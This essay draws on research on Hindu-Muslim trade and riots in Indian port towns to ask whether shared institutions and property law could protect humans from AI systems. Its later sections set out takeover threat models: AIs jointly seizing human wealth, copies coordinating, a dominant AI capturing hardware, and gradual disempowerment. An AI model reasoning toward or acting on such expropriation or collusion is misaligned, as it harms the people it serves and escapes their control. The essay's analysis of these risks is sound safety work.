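Muslims in the old port towns lost their special role in shipping, but they kept doing work their neighbours didn't do. In a 2005 survey of 14,820 urban households, Muslims made up about 18 percent of the population in districts headquartered in a medieval port, but nearly 40 percent of small traders and 26 percent of people in organized business. In other cities, more Muslims were artisans and labourers. Bohras often sold hardware, leather and other goods that caste Hindus customarily avoided.

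The institutions therefore outlasted the ocean trade, but they never had to keep the peace between groups that had no economic need of each other. They also steered people into new work that the other group found useful, so the fear of losing a supplier could explain some of the peace that Jha credits to institutions.

Protection may also have lasted longer in India than in Germany because Europeans took over much of the shipping. Hindus in the ports had less need of Muslim shippers but didn't compete with them, unlike the Protestants who took up moneylending and became rivals of the minority they had relied on.

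The medieval ports were poorer than other towns on average, so wealth doesn't explain the result. But Muslims in port districts owned about as much as their non-Muslim neighbours, whereas in other cities they owned less. This fits Jha's idea that the institutions shared the gains, although a minority that does well can also attract violence.

Migration explains part of the change after 1950. The partition of India in 1947 forced 17.9 million people to move, and towns that lost more of their Muslims later had fewer riots. Even after accounting for this migration, Jha found about three fewer riots in medieval ports than in similar towns.

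Later migration strained the institutions. Surat had serious riots in December 1992, after a Hindu crowd destroyed a mosque in Ayodhya. The Independent reported that the city's Hindu and Muslim businessmen had depended on each other and cooperated, but that by then newcomers made up some 70 percent of the population. *Backward Communities and Migrant Workers in Surat Riots* (Engineer 1994) found that Hindu migrant communities had backed the Hindu nationalists. A local social scientist told The Independent that politicians deserved more of the blame. The political scientist Ashutosh Varshney, writing for SSRC, an American research council, notes that Surat's old city largely avoided riots, unlike its shantytowns. The old arrangements seem to have worked best among people who had grown up with them.

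### When the state did not protect people

The ports' advantage was greatest where rulers had less reason to protect Muslims, which suggests that police did not keep the peace there without help from guilds or charities. A port's chance of a riot between 1850 and 1950 fell by a further eight percentage points for each century less of Muslim rule before 1707. After independence, the ports' advantage grew as elections approached, particularly in states with little competition between parties, where politicians needed Muslim votes less.

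The hardest test came in Gujarat in 2002, when violence that followed the burning of a train at Godhra killed at least a thousand Muslims. *'Unfinished business'* (Jha 2014) compared towns within the state and found that medieval ports were 25 percentage points less likely than similar towns to have a riot in the two months after the fire. Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles from the port of Surat and with a similar share of Muslims, had 24 days of rioting in which more than 324 people died. It had been a political capital, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same patrons.

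In the next election, the Hindu nationalist BJP, whose state government many people considered complicit, gained votes in Gujarat as a whole. In the port towns its share of the vote fell by 6.8 points relative to other towns in the same districts.

Party politics may explain part of this pattern. Dhattiwala and Biggs (2012), in *The Political Logic of Ethnic Violence*, studied 216 towns and rural areas and found that killing was most likely where the BJP faced the closest contest and least likely where it was strong. Jha also found that towns with a history of competition between the two groups were marginal seats before the riots. So politicians may have had less to gain from violence in the ports, regardless of the local institutions.

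Local institutions seem to have provided some of the protection that the state failed to give. But India always had an army and courts, even when politicians were slow to use them, and the institutions only had to discourage riots. The institutions had not stopped the Portuguese, who came with warships and took no part in them.

### Humans as the useful minority

Humans dealing with AI would be in the position of the Muslim traders, the weaker side with a useful service to sell. Human work complements what AI systems do as long as they still gain from it, but it is much easier to copy than the Hajj. Jha regards skills as poor protection in the long run because others can learn them, and AI companies are already working to automate human jobs. Humans would be safer if they could offer something a machine couldn't learn to do itself, such as the willing cooperation of billions of people, but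 that is valuable only to an AI that wants it.

The gains would be easy to share as long as billions of people competed to sell their work, because competition would keep their prices low. Low prices would also protect people, though not pleasantly, because an AI would gain little by robbing them. A few thousand indispensable technicians could charge far more, giving an AI more reason to coerce them.

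Humans could also pay a powerful AI to protect them from other AIs. But Jha argues that when commercial minorities in Kenya and Indonesia paid rulers for protection, the payments gave those rulers a reason to allow occasional attacks, as similar payments had in Germany.

*Trading for peace* (Jha 2018) adds that a mobile group can threaten to leave, while a group that can't leave may do better if its work is hard to supervise, because it can withhold some of that work when others treat it badly. An AI able to watch every worker would remove that advantage, and withholding work would achieve nothing if nobody wanted it.

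All three conditions fail once AI systems gain nothing from humans. There is no complementary work left, AIs can already do whatever made humans useful, and there are no gains to share. Until then, institutions might keep finding new work for people, as they did in the ports. VoxDev's *Conflict resolution* describes business incubators set up by Ismaili Muslims, which match Ismailis with people of other faiths in complementary jobs. A similar body could direct people towards whatever work AIs still found worth buying. The Indian evidence is therefore encouraging only for the time between AI self-sufficiency and the end of gains from trade.

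The riots in Surat suggest another difficulty, because every new AI model is a newcomer, and a company can replace all its systems with one in a day. Bohra children grow up with their parents' customs, but a new model will follow its predecessor's arrangements with humans only if its training or circumstances make it do so.

### Building before the need is gone

People in the ports built most of their institutions while both sides had a lot to lose. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a joint court would cost an AI 30 to set up and 1 a year to run, and would save it 4 a year in disputes with humans. The AI would gain a net 3 a year, so the court is worth building if the AI expects more than ten years of trade.

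If trade later shrinks and the court saves only 2 a year, the AI would need more than 30 years of trade to justify building one. But it would keep a court it already had, because the 30 is already spent and the court still saves more than it costs to run. So an institution can survive at a level of trade too low to justify building it.

Some evidence suggests that it isn't always too late to act once trade has begun to decline. Hindus in Gujarati ports didn't widely observe the ban on sailing until Muslim dominance was already weakening. Jha suggests that the ban may have been a response to growing competition between the two groups. But each group still had something to gain from the other at that point.

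Once trade ends, the court saves the AI nothing and costs it 1 a year. The AI will close it unless closing is expensive. If closing cost 20, perhaps because the AI had built its records and contracts around the court, the AI would need 20 years to recover the money. But if the court also protected human land worth 5 a year to the AI, closing it would gain the AI 6 a year and pay for itself in a little over three years. The more humans own that an AI wants, the more expensive it must be to close the institution that protects them if that institution is to survive.

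Jha counts something as an institution partly because no individual can easily undo it. A Hindu merchant who ignored the ban on sailing would have faced his whole community's disapproval. One AI among many might also face consequences for breaking a rule that the others kept. But a dominant AI would face no such disapproval, and a million copies of one system might all decide to break the rule at once.

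The Bohras had about six centuries between their conversion and the end of Muslim dominance at sea. Cotra estimates that humans may have less than ten years before AI is self-sufficient. Because AI systems can't yet sign their own contracts, humans might spend that time building good institutions with AI companies, and then have to deal with AI systems that have never taken part in those institutions.

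## Property law among AIs: would it still cover humans?

An AI that gains nothing from humans has no use for a court that settles its disputes with them, but it may still need one for disputes with other AIs. If that court also protected human property, humans could be safe even with nothing to sell. The institutions in the Indian ports were never tested under these conditions. Whether shared law would still protect humans depends on whether AIs could exclude them without weakening the protection AIs give one another.

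### Choosing a country to retire to

Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) made the original case for relying on shared law. When Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like in the future, most wanted weak ones that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts at a then-recent workshop were willing to accept powerful robots, but thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

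Hanson thinks both groups miss the point. Someone who has to emigrate wants a country where she can sell her skills, buy things cheaply and be safe from thieves. She doesn't look for one full of sickly people, or choose by reading surveys of what the locals believe. If she is retiring, her skills matter less, but she still wants to be safe from thieves. Humans living among far more capable robots would be like retirees. Hanson argues that they could live comfortably on what they own, provided that the robots use the same law with humans as among themselves.

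One reader of Hanson's post commented that if we can build robots to value obeying the law, we could presumably give them other good values too. That is a fair point, but Hanson's proposal doesn't require robots to value the law for its own sake if they have some other reason to obey it. In his short post, Hanson doesn't say what that reason would be once robots could safely ignore human owners.

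*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests one reason AIs might still respect human property. It starts with one AI facing one human, where the AI will take the human's property if it is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus the value of anything the human would have produced with it. In a large group where nobody is stronger than everyone else combined, however, law works because most members will side with the victim of a theft. Anyone who wants to rob a minority first has to recruit a majority, and each potential recruit might report the plot. Even if the plot succeeds, the robbers now belong to a smaller group that has robbed a minority before, so the next robbery will be easier to organize, and many of them could be its victims.

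Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, builds on Hanson's idea. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. Under his proposal, humans could live entirely off what they own, whereas Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on AIs wanting to hire them.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could change the constitution to make it legal, and they would win any war. He thinks the main reason is that nobody's property would look safe afterwards, so people would stop working and investing. He points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks took over industry, seized crops and tried to do without private trade. He told Filan in episode 48 of AXRP (2026) that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent.

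Russia was also fighting a civil war, which must account for some of the collapse. And the Bolsheviks threatened almost everyone's property. Their failure shows that an economy does badly when no owner is safe, but AIs that robbed only humans might keep every other owner safe.

### What each AI would put at risk

An illustrative model shows how strong the fear of being next would have to be. Suppose humans hold a share *h* of all wealth, and *n* equally strong AIs split the rest equally. Together, the AIs can take everything humans have at no cost and divide it among themselves. But this sets a precedent, which creates a chance *q* that each AI will later lose the share it started with. (We assume it will already have spent what it took from humans.)

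Each AI gains *h*/*n* and risks losing (1 − *h*)/*n*. It comes out ahead only if

*h*/*n* > *q*(1 − *h*)/*n*, or *q* < *h*/(1 − *h*).

The number of AIs doesn't affect whether robbing humans pays, because it divides both what each AI would gain and what it would risk. For example, if humans together hold a tenth of all wealth and nine AIs hold a tenth each, each AI would gain about 1.1 percent of all wealth by robbing humans and put its own 10 percent at risk. The robbery therefore pays only if the chance of losing that 10 percent is below about 11 percent.

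| Humans' share of wealth | An AI gains by taking it only if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

A small human share is safer because there is less to take and each AI has more of its own to lose. This agrees with the earlier model of asset shares, in which an AI kept the peace only if it already owned most of what it could win. A small share needn't mean poverty. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 1 percent of it would be ten times the size of today's whole economy.

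The table also shows that AIs' fear of setting a precedent protects humans least when humans own a lot. Today humans own practically everything, so they would need other defences, such as control of the army and the power supply, until AIs had acquired property worth protecting.

In the model, *q* does not depend on *h*, which may be wrong. AIs might be less alarmed by the seizure of a hundredth of the world's wealth than by the seizure of a tenth. If *q* were always half of *h*, the robbery would be profitable however much humans owned. Owning a small share makes humans safer only if AIs are alarmed mainly because a whole class of owners has lost everything, regardless of the amount.

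Some AIs may also be too strong to fear being robbed next. Filan described a world in which the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do the rest. Assadi replied that if the strongest AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Suppose the strongest AIs hold 60 percent of all wealth and humans hold 1 percent. Taking all of the humans' wealth would make the strongest AIs about 1.7 percent richer, so a strike that cost them 2 percent of their wealth would deter them.

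Filan answered that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. This gives AIs more reason for conquest than the other 49 states have to seize Alaska, since states can't use captured land to copy themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own computers, leaving nothing to steal. Filan considered it an open question whether the strongest AIs could secure the hardware well enough to prevent that.

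### Robbing only the useless

Filan's biggest doubt was that AIs might take property only from owners who produce nothing, in which case an AI with a job would have no reason to worry. Assadi replied that AIs will become obsolete too. An old model with savings and no work would be in the same position as a retired human, so any AI that expects to be replaced has a reason to oppose a rule that only workers can own things.

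This reply depends on AIs continuing to improve long after humans have fallen behind, and on old models being unable to keep up through upgrades. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, if AIs could. Filan pointed out that engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, whereas nobody designed the brain.

An AI that wants paperclips could also avoid an unprotected retirement by leaving its savings to a newer model with the same goal, so that a working AI always owned the savings. But it would have to trust its heir, and by Joshua Gans's argument, even an AI may find it difficult to build another AI that it can trust.

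Filan also raised the way humans treat pigs. If people feared setting a bad precedent, they might spare pigs in the hope that AIs would later spare people. Assadi answered that pigs can't take part in an agreement not to kill, and that most people have never thought about how AIs will treat humans. But people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and Filan's impression was that most of them still eat meat. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that fear of setting a precedent has little effect when the victims are very different from anyone who might be next.

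A single breach could also set off others. Filan imagined each AI having a 0.5 percent chance of taking something from humans, after which the rest would have less reason to hold back. If the chances were independent, 100 AIs would have about a 39 percent chance of at least one breach, and 1,000 AIs would be almost certain to have one. A larger number of AIs therefore makes an isolated theft more likely, even though it makes a conspiracy harder. Assadi suggested that AIs might police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. For this to work, AIs would have to punish small thefts from humans before anyone had robbed an AI.

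### A line drawn at humans

AIs that fear setting a precedent for robbing one another might not think that robbing humans would set one. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that robbing a clearly distinct minority can look like a special case. The robbers can all see where to stop, and each can expect the others to stop there too. A clear division also makes the robbery easier to organize, because everyone expects AIs to side with AIs.

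Laws have often excluded whole peoples in this way. The Cherokee had signed treaties with the United States, taken up modern farming and set up a government like the American one. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars more expensive.

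He may be right about the wars. But the settlers who took Cherokee farms could still feel secure in their own. The seizures mainly damaged trust in dealings with other tribes, which, like the Cherokee, were outside the settlers' group. In the model, *q* was close to zero for a white farmer. If AIs could separate humans from themselves in a similar way, even a very small human share would be worth taking.

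Assadi's counterexample is Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the poem that begins "First they came". Niemöller supported Hitler at first, and turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own church. Persecution had spread beyond the limits he expected. But it reached his church because some people counted as both Christian and Jewish. Hardly anyone counts as both human and AI, though digital copies of human brains might, if they ever exist.

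Assadi also doubts that AIs would choose this line. Most ways to divide the world into two sides never lead to war, and coalitions might include both humans and AIs. He thinks that denying AIs rights would be the surest way to unite them against humans. He also notes that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although it is far better at organizing people and money. The two have always lived under the same law. The clearest case he knows of a stronger group rationally taking everything is the British colonization of Tasmania, where the two sides shared no law and the gap in technology was enormous.

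If Amazon took the ice cream seller's cart, though, he could go to the police, who answer to a government that Amazon doesn't control. In a world run by AIs, AIs would control both the companies that might take a person's property and the police that person would go to for help.

AIs could also take human property without naming humans in any law. Suppose a plot of land earns its human owner 2 a year but would earn an AI 50, and the AIs introduce a tax of 10 a year on every plot. Working AIs could easily pay it, but humans would have to sell. Because the tax applies equally to everyone, it wouldn't make working AIs feel their own property was unsafe. An obsolete AI whose land earned only 5 would also have to sell, so AIs that feared becoming obsolete would still have some reason to oppose the tax.

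Assadi's argument is mainly about total expropriation. He told Filan that Thomas Jefferson's plan for Native Americans was economically rational, though he didn't say it was just. Under that plan, they would sell most of their land, partly under force, in exchange for farm tools and training. If AIs followed Jefferson's example, humans would survive but keep only a fraction of their property.

### AIs that act as one

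Property law is useful to AIs only if they have trouble cooperating without it. If they could act together perfectly, they could rob humans and agree never to rob each other. Assadi doubts they will manage this, because greater intelligence doesn't remove private information or commitment problems, the two causes of failed bargains in Fearon's theory.

AIs could try to prove their intentions by showing each other their code, but a neural network is hard to understand even when its internals are visible. They could also jointly build a treaty bot, an AI whose only job is to enforce their agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it, and a weaker party might be unable to inspect it properly.

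These are good reasons to expect imperfect cooperation, but AIs could take humans' property without solving every problem between them. They would need to agree to take it and not to go on to take each other's, and a clear line between humans and AIs would help with both. Copies of the same system would find it easier still to agree if they shared the same goals. Hanson's argument depends on there being several owners with different goals, and a million copies of one AI might count as only one owner.

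A single AI stronger than everyone else combined would need no allies and have nothing to fear from a precedent. Assadi accepts that property rights wouldn't help much in this case. How likely this case is depends partly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, AIs that improve their own software could progress faster and faster. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent years.

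But he puts the chance of such an explosion at only 5 to 10 percent, because progress so far has also relied on more chips and data, which would be hard to expand in time. He told Filan that the risk of a catastrophe such as extinction would be about 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These are one person's guesses. Much of the risk that would remain with property rights comes from the possibility of a dominant AI.

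A few strong AIs could be nearly as dangerous as one. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that three agents who together match everyone else's power could plan a takeover much more easily than millions could. Because only a few companies make the most capable systems, a few strong AIs could be a more likely outcome than either a single dominant AI or many equal ones.

### Losing power without losing property

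Humans could also keep everything they own and still end up powerless. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Governments also need people to pay taxes, obey laws without constant coercion, and serve as police and soldiers who could refuse an order.

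AI could remove these protections without any system trying to seize power. Companies would replace workers to keep up with competitors, so governments would come to depend on taxing AI profits. Governments would then lose less by neglecting citizens, and automated police would make it harder for citizens to object. Meanwhile, AI businesses would bid up the price of land and energy. A retired couple might still own their house and pension but be unable to afford heating. Because no one would have broken property law, AIs would have no reason to fear a precedent that threatened their own property.

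Courts might also stop being useful to people while still being open to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-written law could become too complex for humans to understand without an AI's help. A person's right to sue would then be useful only if she had a competent AI adviser that acted in her interest.

The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or other resources. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who pay no taxes participate less in politics, and that the government can use its revenue to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. They offer this as an illustration and don't test it.

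The record of oil-rich states is mixed. Equatorial Guinea has earned a great deal from oil while most of its people have stayed poor. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. It is also hard to know whether oil keeps governments undemocratic or whether undemocratic governments are slower to develop other sources of income.

In two Gulf monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens are roughly a tenth of the population and generally live well, while the foreign workers on whom the economy depends have far fewer rights. People whose labour a state hardly needs can therefore still do well out of it if they have the right legal status, which is encouraging for Hanson's idea of humans as retirees.

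However, Gulf rulers still need their citizens' consent and some of their service, and discontented citizens could overthrow them. An AI-run state might need neither consent nor soldiers. Oil states are therefore much better evidence about governments that don't need their people's taxes than about governments that don't need their people at all.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar work, points out that these accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People who noticed that they were losing power might try to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so interrupting progress would become harder the longer people waited.

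### What would human property be worth?

*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that capital, including money, factories and data centres, will matter more once AI can do all the work, although many people expect money to stop mattering. If labour is worth little, people's power comes from capital, and society has less incentive to care about anyone who has none.

But owning capital today may not be enough. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares today's owners to landowners during the industrial revolution. Industrialists started with much less wealth but soon overtook the landowners because factories earned higher returns than land. AI may create new kinds of capital that leave today's owners behind in the same way.

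Suppose humans and AIs each own half of all wealth, and human wealth grows by 2 percent a year while AI wealth grows by 10 percent. The human share falls to a tenth after about 29 years and to a hundredth after about 61, although by then humans are more than three times as rich as at the start. In the precedent model, this shrinking share makes humans safer from robbery, but it also leaves them less able to outbid AIs for land or influence the law. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a worse possibility, in which AI concentrates the world economy so much that democratic institutions break down.

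People who own nothing would depend on redistribution. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* explains that the debate over redistribution is mainly about how much control over capital citizens should get. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if citizens live on government payments, the government gains power over them just as it stops needing them.

The precedent argument is another reason to prefer ownership over a monthly payment. The law protects human-owned shares in the same way as AI-owned shares, so AIs have a reason to oppose seizing shares from humans. A monthly payment that only humans receive has no such protection, because AIs could vote to stop it without making their own property any less safe.

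### One law for both

Property law shared by AIs and humans could protect humans after AIs had stopped needing them, but only if there were several AIs with different goals, each was at risk of losing its property, and they had no easy way to single out humans. No court could punish AIs for overthrowing it, so the law would protect humans only as long as enough AIs wanted to keep it.

In 2026, humans and AIs do not share a system of property law. Salib and Goldstein describe AIs as having neither legal rights nor duties, and contracts with them as unenforceable at best. Saudi Arabia made a robot called Sophia a citizen, according to Cato Unbound, but the award was part of an investment event and doesn't show that she could own property. Under present law no AI is an owner, so the line between owners and AIs is clear.

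*Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends putting humans and AIs under the same laws from the start, to avoid drawing a line between them. It argues that humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-machine combinations, with friendships and trade between humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein's suggestion of special duties for AIs, such as a ban on learning certain jobs, conflicts with this advice. The ban might keep humans useful for longer, but it would remind every AI that the law sets it apart from humans.

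Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP and how much AIs spend without human supervision. This would help people notice that they were losing control while they could still act. But someone would have to record which owners were human and which were AIs, and a coalition of AIs could use that record to identify human owners and take their property.
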